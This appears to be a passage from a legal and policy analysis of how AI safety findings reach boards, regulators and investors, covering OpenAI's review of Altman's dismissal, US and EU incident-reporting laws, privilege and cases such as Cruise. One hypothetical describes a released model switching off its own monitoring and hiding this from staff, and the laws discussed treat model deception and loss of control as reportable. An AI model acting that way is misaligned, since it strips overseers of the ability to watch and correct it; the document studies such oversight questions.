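OpenAI released the summary in March 2024. The committee had hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, after two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose its lawyers Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin for the work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). The firm read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. It briefed the committee several times on its progress and conclusions.

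WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the earlier board. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They had expected his removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". On the committee's recommendation, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and in OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

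Altman rejoined the board, which also elected three new directors. The board adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, added committees and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. A tester could use the hotline to report a safety finding without going through a manager, though OpenAI did not say who would read the reports.

As Fortune (2024) pointed out, OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. It also published no finding on whether the earlier board was right that Altman had not been candid with it. WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement of 17 November, which gave his lack of candour as the reason for dismissing him, had accurately described its decision and reasons. The firm therefore accepted that the directors had acted because they believed he was not being candid with them.

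### Were safety concerns part of the inquiry?

OpenAI described WilmerHale's task as a review of the events around Altman's dismissal. The firm looked at management and governance issues raised with the earlier board, and at others it found itself. That scope could cover a complaint that Altman had misled directors about safety, but it does not clearly cover whether OpenAI's models were safe or whether staff had followed the company's release procedures. OpenAI did not publish the engagement letter, which would show exactly what the firm had to examine.

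The only published conclusion that mentions safety is WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". That finding is about the directors' motives, so it could be true even if managers had skipped a safety review, as long as the directors removed Altman for misleading them about it and not because they thought the product was dangerous.

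Taylor and Summers went further in 2024, when they publicly rejected the account of events given by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had left. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. But a board that decides to keep its chief executive may still need to know whether he gave directors accurate information about safety.

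In April 2026 the New Yorker reported, based on internal documents and more than a hundred interviews, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents before Altman's dismissal and sent them to three directors as disappearing messages. The accompanying memos accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors and of deceiving them about internal safety protocols, according to Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?*. According to NDTV's *Pattern Of Lying*, the magazine also alleged that Altman had told the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, but Toner found that the most controversial ones had never been approved. It further alleged that he had not told the board that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a safety review.

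WilmerHale probably knew of at least some of these complaints, since it interviewed former directors and examined the issues they had heard about. If so, it may have addressed the complaints in its briefings to the committee. The summary mentions none of them, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

*An OA update*, a 2024 forum post, relays second-hand claims that the lawyers looked only at the dismissal and offered witnesses no confidentiality. The first claim roughly fits OpenAI's own description. The second, if true, would be just the usual Upjohn warning, but it would have been uncomfortable in this case because Altman was already running the company again when the interviews began, and some of the witnesses worked for him.

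### The missing report

When the inquiry started, Bloomberg Law said a key question was whether the firm would produce a written report. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that it did not, and Mint adds that the findings were limited to oral briefings. OpenAI's statement fits this account because it mentions briefings and a summary but not a report. The statement does not rule out slides, interview notes or a memo on a particular point.

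The breach study found that law firms often report orally, so the absence of a written report does not show that anyone had something to hide. OpenAI's board committee said it had given WilmerHale the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and directors Taylor and Summers stressed that commissioning the review was the first step they took on the board.

Another possible reason for caution, which OpenAI did not give, is that Altman rejoined the board as the review ended. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so under *Kalisman* a written report might have let him read what his colleagues had told the lawyers about him, unless the committee withheld it from the full board.

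Relying on briefings makes it harder for later directors to find out what the inquiry learned. The three directors elected in March 2024 joined after it had finished. If one of them wanted to know what witnesses had said about safety approvals, she would have to rely on what Taylor and Summers remembered or ask for WilmerHale's files, which the committee might be entitled to withhold. A director who joined in 2026 would have even more difficulty, because Taylor's and Summers's memories would have faded further.

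A report would also have helped outsiders judge the committee's independence. According to NDTV's account of the New Yorker article, during the negotiations over Altman's return he messaged Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and Adam D'Angelo, with Taylor to handle the investigation. Those three formed the new board, and Taylor helped choose the investigators. Taylor and Summers say the former board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve, and the message does not show that Taylor favoured Altman. But a bare statement of confidence from the overseers of an inquiry is weak evidence when its subject suggested who should oversee it. According to Mint, an anonymous person close to the inquiry told the New Yorker that the inquiry had not found Altman to be a model of integrity, but nobody can check this without a report.

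### What witnesses said under oath

More came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also oversees the federal Meta cases. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and several people central to the dismissal testified about what they knew. The trial did not reveal WilmerHale's findings.

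Toner said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and that she was used to directors "not being ... informed about things", the Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before that release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis is close to one side of the case because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But Toner has no such tie, and her account agrees with Zilis's.

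McCauley described resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers. The local news site Piedmont Exedra quoted her as saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, gave the testimony that bears most directly on safety findings. She said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip a pre-release review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. If Murati is right, the lawyers had not exempted the model from review, but anyone who did not check with them could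 have accepted the claim that they had. Her testimony does not show what the directors heard about that model.

Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a paid expert on nonprofit governance. They asked him to assume what they hoped to prove, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was necessary. Without confirming these claims, Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

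Altman told the jury he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and OpenAI's lead lawyer called the attacks on him character assassination, according to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had always been honest in their direct dealings. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about his financial conflicts, but he joined the board only after Altman's dismissal, so he had no first-hand knowledge of what the earlier directors had received. When Musk's lawyer put the former directors' accusations to Altman, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of them.

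The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), so no court has ruled on whether the testimony about the board is true. The witnesses testified under oath and had first-hand knowledge, but some had fallen out with Altman.

Some witnesses also blamed the earlier board's lawyers, saying the directors had followed bad legal advice when they fired Altman. Experts interviewed in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

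### The request from Congress

On 8 May 2026, during the trial, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about a different internal inquiry (House Oversight Committee, 2026). After Altman's return, OpenAI's board had reportedly created an audit committee to review conflicts of interest among its directors and officers. Comer asked for all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies, and for a briefing from an officer responsible for the committee's work. He set a deadline of 22 May.

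The letter concerns money rather than safety, and Comer did not ask for WilmerHale's findings by name. His main example was a proposal that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million of his own money. The audit committee's findings were never disclosed either, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately comment, and it is unclear what, if anything, it later gave Comer's committee.

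Comer is not a neutral critic. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* reports that he had supported Musk's work for the federal government the year before. But his letter repeats a press report that some employees who disliked the Helion proposal stayed out of the Slack channel set up to discuss it because they feared their comments might end up in court. If staff avoid writing down doubts about an investment for that reason, they may do the same with doubts about a model's safety.

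### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit parent controls the company that builds and sells its models. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised that company as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Because state attorneys general supervise charities, OpenAI needed those in California and Delaware not to object. In return, it made commitments about its Safety and Security Committee.

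The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the committee within the nonprofit. The committee can require safety measures, and can even stop a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. On safety matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company board and its committees, and must receive everything regularly shared with the company's directors, along with any additional safety information they get.

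These are strong powers to act on a finding, but Kolter is guaranteed access only to information that reaches the company's directors. Suppose the misreported weapons test had happened at OpenAI and the general counsel had kept the corrected score of 62 within the legal department. The board would not have the score, so Kolter's right to see the board's information would not give him access to it. The committee could still ask for the test log under its authority to review safety practices, if it had reason to suspect a problem.

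Both states also wanted the nonprofit to have, within a year, a second director who serves only on its board. In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, objects that the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards and so have conflicting duties. That is a fair concern about how they would vote on a costly delay. But the overlap may help information reach the nonprofit, because most of its directors hear directly what the company's board hears.

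The attorneys general have a much weaker claim to receive safety findings. The table combines the California agreement with the commitments announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

| Event | What OpenAI must tell the attorneys general |
|---|---|
| Change in who controls the company, its mission or the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, or a headquarters move out of California | 21 days' written notice to California |
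| Material change to the safety committee's authority | Advance notice to California |
| Significant change in corporate governance | Advance notice to Delaware |
| The safety committee stops a release | No specific notice |
| A dangerous test result, or a law firm's inquiry into one | No specific notice |

California's attorney general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review changes that require 21 days' notice. The notice duties do not cover dismissals, including the October 2026 dismissals of safety staff who had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

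California has a better chance of learning about internal safety findings through regular meetings with OpenAI. Senior managers must be available to the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's mission committee twice a year. OpenAI must agree on an agenda with the office beforehand and supply timely information about its operations and its progress towards its mission. An official could ask whether any reported test score had later changed, or whether outside lawyers were investigating a safety problem. The agreement does not specify whether OpenAI could claim privilege in response to the second question.

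## Which findings must be reported to regulators whatever the lawyers advise?

Under OpenAI's agreement with California, an official may have to ask the right question to learn of a safety finding. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that instead requires developers of the most capable AI models to report specified events without being asked. The duty depends on what happened, so a company can't avoid it by having lawyers discover the event. But these laws mostly cover harm that has already occurred, and they usually don't require a company to report a bad test result.

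### What a company must report and what it can keep

Suppose outside lawyers are interviewing an engineer about a customer's complaint, and he mentions that a released model switched off its own monitoring and hid this from staff. In California, deception of this kind can be a critical safety incident, which the developer must report even if it learned of it in a privileged interview. Under *Upjohn*, privilege covers what the engineer and the lawyers said to each other, but not the underlying facts. Courts also generally treat what a lawyer learns while acting for a client as known to the client, so the company could not claim that only its lawyers knew.

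The company can still withhold the interview notes and its lawyers' views on fault and liability. The state's reporting form covers only the date, a short description of the event, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Stating the reasons comes close to legal analysis, but a company can give its position without handing over the memo behind it.

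Neither state law has a clause on privilege. Both let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but neither lists legal advice as a ground for redaction. Courts rarely read a statute as abolishing privilege unless it clearly does so. A company therefore probably still has to make the required reports but can withhold its lawyers' files from the state.

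Privilege matters more when a company decides not to report. Someone has to judge whether the model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is partly a legal question. If counsel advises that it does not, the company files nothing, the advice stays confidential, and the state never learns that the company considered reporting.

### The three laws compared

California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, as the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) records. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The EU's AI Act contains a general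 duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can choose to sign. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.)

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
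| Trigger | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some deception by a model | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm |
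| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | The same | Harm, chain of events, model's role and company's response; root cause later |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the same for imminent risks | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
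| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | The same | Business secrets protected in enforcement proceedings |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

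The American reporting triggers are narrow. Catastrophic harm means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, must be reported only if it causes death or injury. Under the EU code, the theft alone can count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a company must report within five days.

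Deception by a model is the only American reporting trigger that does not require anyone to have been harmed, and it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. The exclusion is sensible, since developers might run fewer of these tests if they had to report every instance of deception the tests provoked. But it also means that the most careful developers may hold alarming results that no state official has a right to receive as an incident report.

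The penalties for failing to report differ far more than the events that trigger the duty. Both states fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller developers must report but face no fine under these laws if they don't. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a European fine of 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could use its enforcement powers, including fines, only from August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

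Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU code. Meta had not signed it when Christoph wrote in May 2026. A company that does not sign must still report serious incidents under the Act, but the code's deadlines don't bind it.

### When the deadline starts to run

If a reporting deadline depends on the company reaching a conclusion, it may never start to run, as happened with General Motors' ignition switch.

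The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a company 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. A company that waits for its law firm's final opinion could therefore miss the deadline, and the state could prove this from the test logs and emails without seeing the opinion. The EU code also covers cases in which a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved. California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident. A court might read that as discovering the facts, but a company could argue that it had not discovered an incident until its lawyers decided that the event qualified as one.

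Investigations often turn up the worst facts after the first report. In both states a developer that learns more "may" amend its report, so if its law firm found a more serious cause a month later, the developer would have no duty to file again. Companies that sign the EU code must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

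Even if a developer's counsel wanted only an oral briefing, the developer would therefore still have to give the AI Office a written explanation of what went wrong. American courts would probably not treat that explanation as privileged, since the company would have had to write it anyway, though in some courts the company could cite *Kellogg* to argue that it is privileged.

Companies will worry that such a document could be used against them. The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice. The two state laws contain no similar assurance. They exempt the government's copy of an incident report from public-records requests, but an injured person who sues could still ask the developer for its own copy. American lawyers therefore have a reason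 to keep the "short and plain statement" very brief.

### Are in-house lawyers' files protected in Europe?

Communications with a company's own lawyers have weaker protection under EU law than in the United States. In 2003 the European Commission investigated the chemical company Akzo Nobel and its subsidiary Akcros for possible anti-competitive practices and examined documents at their British premises. The companies claimed privilege over internal emails with an in-house lawyer. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected the claim in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd v Commission* (2010), holding that privilege in competition cases does not cover internal communications with in-house lawyers. It reasoned that an employee cannot be as independent of the company as an outside lawyer.

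No court has yet confirmed that this rule applies to the AI Act. In *EU Legal Professional Privilege and In-house Lawyers*, the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran expects the Commission to argue that it does and the question to reach the EU courts. A non-binding Commission policy brief of November 2025 opposed giving in-house lawyers privilege even in competition cases. Madden, in *The EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and legal privilege*, discusses privilege as a possible exception to the AI Office's document requests.

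The rules for AI enforcement leave the point open. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs model evaluations and fines, protects business secrets and other confidential information but does not mention lawyers' advice. It reserves full access to the Commission's file for a company's outside lawyers and experts. This resembles the distinction in *Akzo*, but it concerns who may read the Commission's evidence, not what a company may withhold.

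In EU competition cases, privilege covers only communications with outside lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If the same rule governs AI cases, neither the researcher's memo to the general counsel about the misreported weapons test nor a report by an American law firm whose lawyers lack a European qualification would be protected from the AI Office. Whether the documents are privileged in an American lawsuit is a separate question, and the answer may depend on how the company hands them over.

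### Applying the American rules to the misreported test

In the invented weapons-test case, nobody was hurt, nobody stole the weights and the model deceived no one, so there is no critical safety incident. The table applies California's law, assuming that the company's revenue is above $500 million and that its rule about extra safeguards is part of its "frontier AI framework", the safety policy the law requires large developers to publish and follow.

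| Fact | What California requires |
|---|---|
| The model completed 62 tasks, not 22 | No incident report |
| The published release report gave the figure as 22 | No duty to report the error, but the company must not knowingly repeat it |
| The company released the model without the safeguards its framework required | A possible fine for breaking the framework, but no duty to report the breach |
| The company assesses the catastrophic risk of using the model internally | A summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months |
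| The model later gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people | An incident report within 15 days of discovery |

New York's law would give the same results from January 2027, except that the last item would be due within 72 hours.

The ban on false statements comes closest to requiring the company to disclose the corrected score. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must not make them about compliance with their own frameworks. An error that hid a failed threshold would almost certainly be material. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt, which probably covers the original figure if the company had checked its scoring script with ordinary care. The exemption would not cover repeating the figure after the researcher's email. It is unclear under either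 law whether leaving the old report online counts as repeating the figure, and neither law sets a deadline for a correction. A cautious lawyer would advise correcting the report promptly, so legal advice may help bring about disclosure here.

The quarterly summaries are another route, but a weak one. They cover only the developer's internal use of its models, and California lets the company choose a different reasonable schedule, whereas New York's regulator must agree to it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that California's law also doesn't specify what developers should disclose about internal use. A summary could therefore describe the risk as acceptable without giving the score. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark results with each major internal model update or every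 90 days, whichever comes sooner, and give regulators the sensitive details privately.

Lawyers could also affect what goes into these summaries. The duty covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, with no exception for assessments that lawyers commissioned. A company can probably report the risk and leave out the legal advice, but it might argue that summarising such an assessment would reveal the advice, and no court appears to have ruled on this.

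The EU code comes closer to covering the test result itself. A company that has signed it must keep an up-to-date description of its model evaluations, including the results. The corrected score would belong in that description whether or not a lawyer was involved, but the company would have to give it to the AI Office only on request. The code also defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Its incident rules mention near misses only as background to a report on an incident that did happen.

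### What investors must be told

Listed companies have separate duties to their shareholders. American securities law does not require a company to announce all its bad news. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that, under the main anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over a company's silence only when that silence makes something the company said misleading.

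A listed company that suffers a cybersecurity incident must disclose it within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and must not delay that decision unreasonably. The theft of a valuable model's weights could qualify even if it hurt nobody, although California would not then treat it as a critical safety incident. The company's annual and quarterly reports must also cover significant risks, major lawsuits and known trends likely to affect the business. None of these rules specifically covers dangerous test results, so disclosure depends on how much a result matters to the business.

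The Ninth Circuit reasoned in a 2021 case against Alphabet that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true. In 2018, Alphabet staff had found a software bug that had exposed private data of Google+ users for about three years. In a memo, the legal and policy staff warned that disclosure would probably attract regulators' attention, and the company did not disclose the bug. In its next two quarterly reports, it told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Shareholders sued after the Wall Street Journal revealed the bug that October. The court allowed much of the case to continue, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle.

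A listed developer in the weapons-test case would face the same difficulty if it told investors that its models "could" fall short of its safety policy while knowing that one already had. But the legal test is whether a finding matters to an investor, so one that threatens the public but not the share price may never meet it. Private companies don't file these periodic reports, although the ban on fraud applies when they sell shares.

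### Cruise and the incomplete report

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, had a clear duty to report a crash but left out the most important fact, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

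Cruise staff met federal and state officials the next day. They planned to play the video of the crash without explaining it, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, described the collision but omitted the dragging. On 24 October the state suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars.

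Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers found that the staff who met regulators knew or should have known about the dragging, and that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the full video. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that staff intended to mislead. By then the chief executive had resigned and the company had dismissed nine other leaders, including its chief legal officer.

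| Authority | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million penalty and a plan to improve reporting |
| U.S. Department of Justice | $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement |

In the agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more forgiving conclusion, and it is a reason not to treat a law firm's findings as conclusive, even when the company publishes them at length. The fines totaled about $2.1 million. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

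A developer could give a similarly partial account under the new AI laws. California requires only a short description of an incident, so a developer could mention a model's first failure and omit what it did next, although the state could seek a penalty if the description was misleading. The EU code calls for the chain of events and requires a company to record which items it does not yet know, which makes an omission easier to spot. The larger difference from the Cruise case is that Cruise's regulators knew of an injured woman and a crash scene and could ask for the video, whereas a misreported weapons test leaves nothing outside the company for an official to notice.

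### Filings so far and the federal bills

There is no official public count of reports under the AI laws yet. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether California has received few reports because little has gone wrong, because the definition is narrow, or because companies have decided their incidents do not qualify. Even the summaries will omit incidents that companies chose not to report.

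Congress is considering three larger proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article by the news site Transformer. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would most change how findings reach the government, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who could read the original test log might find the 62 completions without waiting for the company to decide whether the error was an incident.

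## What happens when a regulator asks for more?

In the invented weapons-test case, neither state's AI law would require the company to report its corrected score as an incident. An authority that hears of the error another way, perhaps from a former employee or a newspaper, can still ask about it. It can offer leniency in return for information, or demand documents and go to court if the company refuses. A company that cooperates has good reason to hand over facts but withhold its lawyers' analysis, while one that resists can take years to produce even unprivileged documents.

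### What cooperation earns

Federal prosecutors make the most explicit offer. In March 2026 the Department of Justice released its first corporate enforcement policy for all criminal cases. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up what it gained from the misconduct and compensate the victims.

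Full cooperation does not require a company to waive privilege. According to an opinion piece in Corporate Compliance Insights, the US Justice Department once tied leniency to waiver but backed down after Congress reacted. Under a later memorandum from the deputy attorney general, summarised by the law firm Covington (2022), full cooperation meant disclosing all relevant facts that were not privileged.

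In the weapons-test case, the company could give prosecutors the test log, the researcher's email and the names of everyone who worked on the scoring script, but withhold the memo to the general counsel and the interview notes. *Upjohn* drew the same line between facts and communications, but it works better for the authority here. The tax officials in *Upjohn* had to get the facts by questioning employees themselves, whereas a company that wants credit has to volunteer what it knows. If the script's author admitted to counsel that he had known of the error, the company would probably have to disclose that he had known, though it could still withhold the notes of his interview.

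However, the offer covers only crimes. A high score on a weapons test is not a crime, so a company that volunteers one has nothing for prosecutors to forgive. Prosecutors might take an interest if the company had used the figure of 22 to sell the model while knowing it was false. Even then, AI safety is not among the priorities in the directive that the department's fraud division issued on 1 October 2026, which concentrates on health care, government programmes, tax and tariffs. Under the directive, though, prosecutors are to give "great weight" to threats to safety, to concealment and to what managers knew, all of which could count against a developer that hid a dangerous result.

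Prosecutors also can't make promises on behalf of the customers, shareholders and state governments that may sue later. Companies keep their lawyers' reports private mainly because of those possible lawsuits.

### Why companies rarely hand over the report itself

A company that shows privileged material to one outsider usually loses the protection against all of them. Companies have asked courts for an exception, known as selective waiver, that would let them show a report to a regulator and still withhold it from people suing them. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, accepted the exception in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Most appeals courts that have considered it since have rejected it, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012).

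Supporters of selective waiver argue that regulators would see more if companies could show them a report without also making it available to every future plaintiff. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because privilege exists to encourage people to be frank with their lawyers, while selective waiver would only encourage them to talk to the government. It left any new protection to Congress, which has created one for some industries, such as banking. The court's reading of privilege is convincing, and it also stops a company from choosing which of its opponents sees the evidence. But under this rule, a developer in California that gives a safety regulator its lawyers' full account should expect injured users to get it as well.

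Some lawyers tried to avoid the problem by describing their interviews aloud instead of handing over notes. In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), a law firm gave the Securities and Exchange Commission detailed oral summaries of what witnesses said. A federal magistrate judge in Florida treated this as equivalent to handing over the notes, so the firm had waived work-product protection for them.

Skadden describes a similar case, in which a company was suspected of paying bribes abroad. The company reported itself to the Justice Department and gave detailed accounts of its interviews, and this cooperation spared it a prosecution. When prosecutors later indicted two former executives, the executives asked for material from the internal investigation. The court held that the company had waived privilege over its interview memos, notes and summaries, and over the documents and communications it had described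 in them, so the executives could obtain these files.

Skadden therefore advises companies to give authorities general conclusions from the interviews as a whole. Courts have indicated that sharing these does not waive work-product protection. Skadden also suggests producing original documents instead of a lawyer's summary of them. An official asking about the weapons test would receive the log and hear that the interviews pointed to a scoring mistake. She might not learn which engineer had doubted the script, or when. She could question the engineers herself, but she would be repeating the lawyers' work. Original documents can also mislead when nobody explains them. Cruise staff, for example, played regulators a crash video and did not mention the dragging.

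These difficulties apply to the lawyers' account of what happened. If the engineers had written their own report on the faulty script for ordinary business reasons, that report would not be privileged, so the company could give it to the regulator without losing any privilege.

### How long it takes to force documents out

An authority can also compel a company to produce documents, usually with a subpoena or, from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a civil investigative demand. The company searches its files, hands over what it considers unprotected and lists the rest in a privilege log. The other side has to contest the privilege claims without seeing the documents. Epic Games, a video game company fighting Apple in court, told the judge that it could base its objections only on the limited information in Apple's logs.

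If the entries look doubtful, the authority can ask the company to recheck them or ask the judge to read the documents privately. When there are thousands of documents, the court may appoint special masters, who are outside lawyers or former judges, to review them on its behalf.

The orders in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2025), by Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, show how slowly this can go. In March 2021 the FTC began investigating whether Amazon had signed people up for its Prime subscription without their knowledge. Amazon produced 29,998 documents during the investigation. In October 2022 one of its in-house lawyers certified, under penalty of perjury, that its privilege logs set out the basis for withholding other documents.

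The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, and in January and April 2024 it asked the company to recheck its privilege claims. Amazon's outside counsel replied that the agency misunderstood how in-house lawyers work. Counsel said they often give advice in meetings or on calls, so an email with no reply from a lawyer may still reflect legal advice. About a year later, Amazon rechecked its logs and dropped its claims over 91 per cent of the log. It produced 69,909 documents, more than twice as many as the FTC had received during the investigation. The last arrived in May 2025, after the deadline for gathering evidence.

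In one document Chun described, an employee who was not a lawyer told another to mark anything about accidental sign-ups as privileged and confidential, and complained that this meant "a lot of adding lawyers to threads". In a second, someone added an in-house lawyer to a discussion of customer confusion to make it privileged. In a third, an in-house lawyer told staff to delete a slide deck because its content was sensitive and it lacked the privilege marking. A copy survived, and Chun found no legal advice in it.

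The point about spoken advice was fair, since lawyers do give advice that leaves little trace in emails. But Amazon did not show the judge a single document whose privilege was debatable, and it had described these documents in its log as reflecting legal advice. Chun concluded that Amazon's conduct was "tantamount to bad faith" and that the company had apparently wanted a tactical advantage.

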